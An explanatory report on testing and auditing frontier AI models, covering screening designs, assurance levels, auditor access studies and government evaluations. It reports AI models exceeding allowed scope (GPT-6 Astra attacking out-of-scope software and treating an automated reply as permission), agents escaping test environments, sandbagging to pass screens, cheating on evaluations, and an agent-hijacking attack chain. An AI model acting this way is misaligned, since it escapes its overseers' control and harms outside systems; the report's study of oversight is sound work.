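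The published report needs enough detail for readers to interpret the score. OpenAI's list of what to report includes the model, tools, safeguards, harness and budget, and how evaluators checked for problems such as cheating and refusals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds the test's purpose and the contexts to which the results apply. The evaluator may have to leave out details of a working jailbreak, and the contract may give the developer further control over publication. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer also decides whether to release the model.

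An audit's findings start to become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model or the tools and filters around it. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's slower-changing features, such as its governance, once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor fast-changing features, such as how the public interface behaves.

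### A fast screen, then experts

Developers produce far more versions of their models than experts could examine for six weeks each. In 2024, Anthropic proposed a two-stage design to limit how much experts have to test. Developers would first run a fast automated screen for many kinds of risk, and experts would then test whatever it flagged.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 model versions are dangerous. The screen catches 95% of the dangerous versions, or 9.5 on average, and wrongly flags 30% of the 90 harmless ones, or 27. The experts therefore receive 36.5 versions. They recognise 90% of the dangerous ones they see, or 8.55, and wrongly judge 5% of the 27 harmless ones to be dangerous, or 1.35. Of the 10 dangerous versions, 1.45 get through, because the screen misses 0.5 and the experts miss 0.95.

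The table compares this design with three alternatives, assuming that the experts are equally accurate in each.

| Design | Versions sent to experts | Dangerous versions caught | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen as described | 36.5 | 8.55 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| No screen, experts examine everything | 100 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Screen catches only 70% of dangerous versions | 34 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.35 |
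| Screen wrongly flags 60% of harmless versions | 63.5 | 8.55 | 1.45 | 2.7 |

The original screen saves the experts almost two-thirds of their work and reduces false alarms, but it misses an extra 0.45 dangerous versions. If the screen catches only 70%, three dangerous versions never reach the experts, so even better experts couldn't catch them. A screen that flags too many harmless versions does less harm at first, since the experts still catch 8.55 dangerous ones. But they have to examine 63.5 versions, and if that makes them rush, they may no longer catch 90% of the dangerous ones they see. This is a good reason to prefer false alarms to missed dangerous versions at the first stage, as long as the experts can keep up.

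The results also depend on how common dangerous versions are. If only one version in 100 is dangerous, the original design catches an average of 0.855 dangerous versions and produces about 1.5 false alarms for every 100 versions. Most of the versions the experts call dangerous would then be harmless, even though nobody has become less accurate.

Nobody knows how many versions are dangerous or what proportion the screen catches, though experts could estimate its catch rate by examining some of the versions it passed. The calculation also assumes that experts would be as good at recognising the dangerous versions the screen misses as those it catches. A model that deliberately underperforms might get past both the screen and the experts. Because developers would run the screen themselves, a company could also let dangerous versions through by using poor elicitation, even without meaning to.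 An auditor therefore has to check how the company runs the screen.

### What an audit adds

The evaluator in the example learns about the versions the developer submitted. An auditor also asks whether those were the right versions to test and whether the developer acted on the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor read internal test results, release checklists, records of decisions and the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The auditor can repeat a sample of the internal tests to check whether staff ran them as described and whether the company published only favourable results. If the company promised to delay a release if the model reached a 50% success rate on a test, the records should show the model's score, who saw it and who approved the release.

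Interviews can show whether people follow the written procedures. A checklist may record that the safety team approved the model, but members of the team may say they had one afternoon to read the results. Auditors should talk to people in security, policy and product teams as well as safety researchers.

To assess security, the auditor needs to know who can access the model's weights and whether an intruder or employee could copy or alter them. Specialists in conventional computer security can do much of this work, but the lead auditor should see their findings.

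A company's internal use of its models is the hardest part for an outsider to see. Records of how the company used its computing hardware may point to a large training run or a powerful internal model that nobody submitted for testing. If the company can't account for how it used the hardware, that is also an audit finding. The auditor can also check that customers are using the model that was tested by comparing statistical patterns in the answers from each.

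Brundage and colleagues think that if the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. They also expect auditors to recommend fixes, which the company could make before the results are published. That is good for safety, but an outsider who reads only a favourable final report may not learn how serious the problems were when the audit began.

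### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much of this work auditors have done and how much they have had to accept without checking.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | One system and the decisions about it | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
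| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records, some training data and logs, interviews across the company | One or more systems and wider company practices | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring and safety-related internal communications | The whole company | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
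| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | The whole company, checked by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They suggest, for example, that these could be companies that in the past year have produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They leave open who should eventually need the higher levels. AAL-4 might be necessary if the United States and China agreed on common safety standards and each wanted proof that the other was complying.

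A January 2026 paper expected AAL-2 to become practicable in the first half of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. It said that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with substantial investment, but that both dates were uncertain. It roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

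The lowest level, AAL-1, is a modest standard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a limited check an audit. Auditors at this level might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The public would learn more from that than from the company's own tests, but it would learn little about the company's other models, and the finding can quickly go out of date.

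### How much access does an auditor need?

The levels are based on the assumption that auditors need deeper access to reach greater confidence. Developers resist giving that access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

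They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives the information an auditor would have and predicts the answer. They trained each probe on examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it was trained on, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output, which is less than "black-box" access at AAL-1, where raw scores are included. The next level added raw scores or word probabilities, and further levels added the activations of hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings.

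| Task for the probe | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether a developer has substituted the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | More access |
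| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so looking inside the model adds little once the auditor has seen enough of them.

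Results differed for substituted answers, where a dishonest developer ran the model on a similar input that produced the opposite answer and reported that answer as the real one. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the final answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Raw scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Going beyond about 100 queries per model brought little benefit.

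The test for lies used existing conversations with language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Hidden instructions had told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, but each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with one hidden layer and only 100 conversations. With one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98. For the Mistral model, however, more data could make up for missing layers.

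Goyal and colleagues conclude that data and computing power can sometimes replace access to the model, and that rules should specify the data, computing power and access needed for each type of audit. Their evidence for substitution is strongest in fairness audits. If the same pattern holds for lending tools, a bank supervisor looking for unequal treatment should ask for thousands of test queries before asking for the model's weights. The supervisor would need deeper access to check that the answers came from that model.

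The results are harder to apply to frontier models. The classifiers in two of the three tasks had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data. The language models were much larger, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on a single task with ready-made conversations. When they tried the lie detectors on kinds of lying not included in the training, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the probe had overfitted to one kind of lie.

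The simulated auditors also differ from real ones, so the results could overstate or understate what a real auditor could do. They learned from answers already labelled as honest or dishonest, which an auditor examining a new model may not have, and some of the published charts show only the best of the 64 runs. But a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, and a human auditor can follow up a strange answer or ask an employee about it. None of the three tasks measured a dangerous ability such as breaking into a network, so the study can't show how much access the evaluator in the opening example would need.

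## Why try out testing before the law requires it?

Legislators who want to require testing of frontier models must either write uncertain methods into law or wait for better ones. Supporters of trial regimes want companies to run voluntary tests and audits in the meantime. Developers also have a self-interested reason to support this, since a voluntary trial may delay a binding law.

### Five arguments for practising first

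The main argument is that nobody yet knows which tests work. In its 2024 proposal, Anthropic said a testing regime could go wrong by using tests that are easy to run but don't measure safety, or tests that measure safety but are hard to run, which would favour companies with more money. Anthropic wanted practice runs, sometimes with third-party oversight, to check that the tests work, that companies can feasibly run them and that an outsider can validate them.

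Trials can show fairly quickly whether a test is practical, because an evaluator soon notices if it takes too long or if a colleague gets a different score. It takes much longer to learn whether passing the test means a model is safe. Disasters are rare, so several years without one could follow a useless test as easily as a good one. Outsiders also learn little from a trial unless the companies publish what went wrong.

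Evaluators and officials need time to learn the work, too. Anthropic expected a testing regime to take a long time to build. It urged governments to start funding one, for example through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and through public computing facilities where academics could study frontier models. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, argues that the most important requirements in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, including risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on prerequisites that the framework doesn't state.

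This argument holds only if voluntary testing trains enough people. Developers decide how much of it to do, and an evaluation firm can't easily hire staff based on one-off contracts. In June 2026, more than two years after its first proposal, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluation still did not exist. Two years may have been too short. But if evaluators need the steady demand that a law would create, legislators who wait for the field to mature first could wait indefinitely.

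Another argument is that rules are hard to remove. Anthropic called regulations "accretive" in 2024 and said it therefore favoured the "minimal viable policy". AI rules have so far been less permanent than this suggests. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. But a president can cancel an order with a signature, while the EU had to pass a second law to delay part of the first. The argument is strongest against a statute that names particular tests, and weaker against one that requires an agency to choose the tests and review them every year.

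Anthropic also feared that a major accident would lead to "knee-jerk" regulation that was stifling and ineffective. This is a reason to hold trials only if laws passed after accidents are usually worse than laws passed calmly, and if the trials produce something legislators can readily adopt. The first condition doesn't always hold, since the United States introduced drug approval after the sulfanilamide deaths, and aviation standards rose after crashes.

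In 2026, alarm was enough to prompt sudden government action without a mass-casualty accident. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) describes a possibly illegal federal order in June that banned the export of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds. An established testing regime might have given officials more options between doing nothing and a ban.

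Shared methods could also help countries recognise each other's results, so developers wouldn't have to repeat tests in each country where they sell a model. In October 2024, Anthropic predicted that common requirements could reduce the cost of operating in several regions. Governments can agree on methods more easily before each has written its own into law. The EU and California already use training-compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

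Recognition also requires governments to trust each other's evaluators, and a trial helps build that trust only if evaluators in different countries test the same models and compare results. National-security tests will probably be the hardest to recognise, because some of the knowledge behind them is classified and a government may not want to rely on a foreign result whose basis it cannot see.

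### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues call the choice between acting and waiting an "evidence dilemma" in their June 2025 report to California's governor, borrowing the term from a review of AI safety by 96 international experts. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

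The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it fairly easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand those effects, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma adds the problem of speed, because a model may gain a dangerous ability between one release and the next. Policymakers can therefore be too late even if nobody has come to depend on the model.

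Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harm after deployment. A voluntary trial can produce some of this evidence, but so can a law. They also want policymakers to consider simulations and comparisons with past technologies, not only harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

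The historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues describe show why it matters who controls the evidence. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies had internal documents on climate risk long before the public understood it. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI developers have the same motives. But if a developer owns the results of a trial, legislators may learn very little from it, even if the developer learns a great deal.

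Early choices can also be hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues show that some of the internet's first technical decisions persisted even after their risks emerged, and argue from this that safety should be considered early. A voluntary standard could persist in the same way. If every developer builds its testing around one method, legislators may later copy that method because it is already in use.

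### Promises that companies can change

One objection to voluntary schemes is that a company can weaken its commitments when they become inconvenient. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out which dangerous abilities Anthropic would test for and what protections it would add if a model had them. In October 2024 Anthropic described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and was convinced that companies could comply with them "while remaining competitive in the marketplace".

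On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic said the old policy had partly worked. According to AINews's summary of the company's account, the policy sped up work on stronger safeguards, and other developers adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic still struggled to determine when a model had crossed a risk threshold. In May 2025, for example, it added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

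In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a few months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a related reason for avoiding rigid commitments. He warned that with a fixed list of requirements, things that matter very little can take up 95% of a company's compliance work while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen several times with its own policies. He gave no data for the 95% figure, which is probably best read as an illustration.

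Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is evidence for both sides. By trying the policy, Anthropic learned that some of its thresholds were hard to apply, and it could change them without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Recent versions also provide for external review.

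A promise to pause may depend on competitors because a company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage while others carry on, a separate problem from the difficulty of measuring a threshold. A law could reduce that disadvantage because, unlike a single company's policy, it would apply to every developer within its reach. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei made a similar point on November 30, welcoming voluntary initiatives such as the White House accord but arguing that a single company's retreat from its commitments is enough to endanger the public.

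Voluntary schemes also cover only developers that agree to take part. Anthropic says it already submits its systems to American and British government evaluators before release, but a developer with more to hide could decline. This limits both the protection a trial offers and what evaluators learn from it. They get little practice with companies that send the wrong version of a model, delay access or dispute every finding, which are the companies a law most needs to deal with.

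Critics also fear that trials delay binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites experts and former government evaluators who think the companies are trying to set the terms of their own safety measures. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A government that doesn't want to legislate can use a trial as an excuse, but it is harder to show that a trial caused a delay, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without it. In the United States, President Trump's opposition to new AI regulation may be enough to explain any delay.

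The companies being tested also help to write the standard. When the Frontier Model Forum described how third-party assessments should work, it drew on the practices of its own member firms and recommended assessments "where appropriate". Anthropic's voluntary programme aimed to produce a roadmap for policymakers, and Anthropic (2026) considers that its June 2026 framework met this goal. Legislators should listen to the people who know most about testing these models, but if they have no comparable proposals from anyone else, they may adopt a developer's priorities along with its expertise.

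### Would testing favour the largest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. In the debate about AI testing, critics worry that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford, and that these developers will supply or fund the people who run the tests.

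In March 2024, Anthropic argued that third-party testing could make regulatory capture less likely by building expertise outside the large companies. A government that can test models itself doesn't have to rely on developers to tell it which rules are necessary. Anthropic thought industry-led consortia might favour expensive methods that the largest companies could most easily afford. It also warned that too many compulsory tests would make capture more likely.

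Whether independent testing has this effect depends on where the testers get their money, staff and access. An evaluator that relies on developers for all three may do little to counterbalance them. Anthropic helped found an industry consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, the year before it warned about such consortia.

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser. Anthropic had recently supported California's disclosure law, SB 53, and Sacks accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and he hoped early openness would prevent reactive restrictions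 like those the nuclear industry had faced. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's June 2026 call for mandatory testing revived the dispute. On the day it appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* explained regulatory capture by imagining established drug companies designing an approval process that generic drug makers couldn't afford. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, to the detriment of start-ups and open-source models.

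Regulation can be harder on small companies than on large ones. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018, when Facebook was facing new regulation, that a large company has the resources to comply with extra rules and a small one may not. How much this matters for audits depends on which companies must have one. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit might cost up to $600,000, which would be 12% of revenue for a start-up earning $5 million a year. But Anthropic's framework would exempt that start-up, because it would cover only developers of very large models that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. For a developer earning $500 million, a $600,000 audit would cost 0.12% of revenue.

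Audit fees may be the smallest part of the burden, though. Anthropic would also require covered developers to protect their models against sophisticated attackers, and a bad assessment could delay a release. Both would be harder on a company just above the threshold than on OpenAI. The threshold might also change, since Anthropic expects developers may eventually need less computation to train a dangerous model. Open-weight developers have the strongest complaint, because they have fewer ways to respond to a bad result.

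Townhall prefers product liability because, it says, liability grows with what a product does, while an audit costs everyone about the same. It complained that Amodei did not mention product liability in his September essay. But the June framework had already stated that complying with federal rules should not in itself protect a company from liability under state law, and Amodei took the same position in his November proposal, according to InfoCom. Developers could therefore face both audits and lawsuits.

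In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends Amodei by pointing out that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic started warning of danger once it had a lead to protect. It is a weaker reply to concerns about the rules' effect, because rules proposed sincerely can still shut out competitors.

The concern about finding independent auditors is harder to dismiss. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, published in May 2026, argued that almost all qualified auditors work for the companies they would audit or for organisations those companies fund. This overlooks the government institutes, but the field is small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for instance, co-led the California report and co-wrote a November 2026 report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Cuéllar, whom Amodei thanked for comments on the June essay,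 now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses both moves and says that both men finished their work on it before changing jobs.

Some critics think Anthropic's proposals are too weak. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, attacked a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices. He said it would override state law without the very strong national standard Anthropic had promised in return. Anthropic replied that it would revise that part. Replacing strict state laws with a weak national one would also be a kind of capture, even if start-ups welcomed it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

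If Anthropic is trying to capture the federal government, it has had little success so far. The government banned exports of two of the company's models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Anthropic's proposals outside the company. But capture can also develop after a law passes, when public attention has moved on and only the regulated companies still have people working on the details.

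### Why Anthropic moved beyond transparency

Anthropic had asked for mandatory external red teaming as early as 2023, but in 2025 it supported laws that mainly required disclosure. Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay that in 2023 and 2024, the company thought future models might help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on their own, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He feared that a detailed law would create pointless work and miss the most serious dangers. He cited the Collingridge dilemma and the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need.

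Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents first, so that legislators could use this evidence to write more precise rules once the risks were clearer. The company helped pass SB 53 and supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities. He also thought that AI could improve enormously in the years Congress might take to pass a law, and that public concern had made policymakers unusually willing to act. He now wanted independent tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

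Mythos was strong evidence of cyber risk. Amodei was more tentative about the other risks, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. In 2024 he had wanted risks to take shape before legislators wrote detailed rules, and by that standard only the case for cyber tests was well established. His case for the other tests depended mostly on how slowly legislation moves. He had become more worried about acting too late than too early. Within months, agents from leading developers had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, which made the risk of losing control more concrete.

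Mythos provided evidence that a model can be dangerous, but not much evidence that evaluators can measure the danger reliably. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this problem by leaving the choice of methods open. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator would form its own view of the risks. This flexibility reduces the chance of writing a bad test into law, but it relies heavily on the judgement of evaluators, whose field Anthropic itself calls young. The company suggests that policymakers could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit it as evaluators gain experience.

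### When has a trial taught enough?

Anthropic's 2024 proposal included no end point for the trial period. Anthropic favored compulsory tests where companies clearly had poor incentives to govern themselves and the public benefit outweighed the burden, but did not specify how much evidence would establish either condition. Judging by the table, how much a trial needs to show depends on what the law would require.

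| Legal requirement | What a trial should show first |
|---|---|
| Publish safety procedures and test results | Companies can do this without helping attackers |
| Give an outside evaluator access | Enough competent evaluators exist, and they can protect confidential material |
| Run a particular test | Different evaluators get similar results, and the score is related to real danger |
| Withhold a model that fails | The pass mark is accurate enough to justify the cost of mistakes |

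Legislators can make disclosure compulsory before all of this evidence is available, while evaluators are still working on particular tests and pass marks. California has done roughly this with SB 53, which Ziosi and co-authors describe in the Carnegie report as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies can check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn in later policies. Unlike participants in a voluntary trial, the companies cannot simply stop disclosing.

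Carnegie and Anthropic agree on a good deal. Ziosi and co-authors also write that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented, and that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" in American AI regulation. They expect many governments to want assurance that companies have tested their models properly before release. But they worry more than Anthropic does about entrenching ineffective policies, and they want California to strengthen its evaluators and get enough information about serious incidents. Anthropic would pass the stricter law now and let evaluators improve while it is in force. Carnegie's approach is safer if bad rules are hard to fix, while Anthropic's is safer if the danger is growing faster than the evidence.

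Legislators could set an end date for a trial and decide in advance what questions it should answer, when evaluators must report and what duty will take effect unless the evidence shows it's unworkable. Companies that opposed the duty would then have a reason to help produce evidence quickly, whereas they benefit from delay in an open-ended trial.

Anthropic is about to try out a shorter version of a rule it wants in law. It plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on future models, according to InfoCom. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait may show how much a pause disrupts research and whether staff find problems during it. It will be less useful for judging how disruptive the longer wait would be, and it won't show whether a competitor would wait that long voluntarily.

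## What have the trial runs shown?

Much of the evidence from voluntary testing comes from developers' agreements with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together. By the end of that year, according to AISI, the two bodies had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. Non-profits and contractors have since run their own trials, some in the developers' offices.

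### What government testers found

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped the CAISI team understand the product's design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two sides exchanged feedback rapidly to resolve such flaws.

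These flaws were in the product around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed them. If the team had stopped a little earlier, it would have wrongly reported two bugs as harmless.

AISI's best-known tests of 2026 measured how well models can attack computer networks. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview on short hacking puzzles and on simulated networks, including a small, weakly defended one called The Last Ones. AISI found continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the networks, where a model must carry out many steps in the right order. Anthropic had cited its own findings to justify limiting access to the model, so AISI's test was more a check on that decision than a cause of it.

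AISI then spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. On December 1, AISI announced that two models had done so.

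| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With only 12 runs, a perfect record is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. But chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Deadlines can also affect the results. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

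Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to intrusions, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network that let the models reach internal systems from the start, as if they were already past the outer defences, though they still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test models starting both outside and inside those defences in the next version.

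Other test conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI said better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could each have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The NCSC still advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. For a bank supervisor, the result suggests that such attacks may soon be cheap enough to be worth planning for.

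### Did outside tests agree with the developer's?

AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, to see whether it would stay within its instructions. The model worked on a security task in a simulation, without the classifiers OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed an attack on software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

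GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked other systems.

OpenAI had drawn a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

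Both findings may be correct, since GPT-6 Astra may keep to its instructions more often in ordinary coding and less often in difficult hacking tasks. A customer who relied only on OpenAI's summary would have had a misleading impression of how the model behaves in the hacking tasks, which is a good argument for outside tests. But AISI published its result on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so early customers had to decide without it. AISI also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

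The outside and internal results agreed more closely on hacking ability. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which under its policy required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

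Government testers have also examined models whose developers had no agreement to give them access. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed leading closed American models in cyber capability. Separately, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The figures are limited to hacking, but they suggest that after a dangerous closed model is released, defenders have only months before anyone can download a similar one.

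### Testing applications in Singapore

In Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested whether each finished application worked well enough for its purpose, in fields including healthcare and finance.

The organisers concluded that the risks worth testing depended heavily on the setting, and that suitable test data was rarely available in advance. They also found that checking only an application's final output might not be enough, because an error could arise at an earlier step, such as retrieving a document.

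For the hospital's assistant, this kind of trial would be more useful than anything AISI learned from Zero Energy, because a tester could use records like the hospital's own. However, testers have to repeat the work for each application, and they would not learn from it whether the underlying model could help an attacker. Singapore's pilot and the British tests therefore support the proposed division of labour between sector regulators and model testers, though neither was designed to compare the two approaches.

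### How much can cheating change a score?

In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating doesn't necessarily ruin a test if evaluators notice it, but they then have to decide how to count it.

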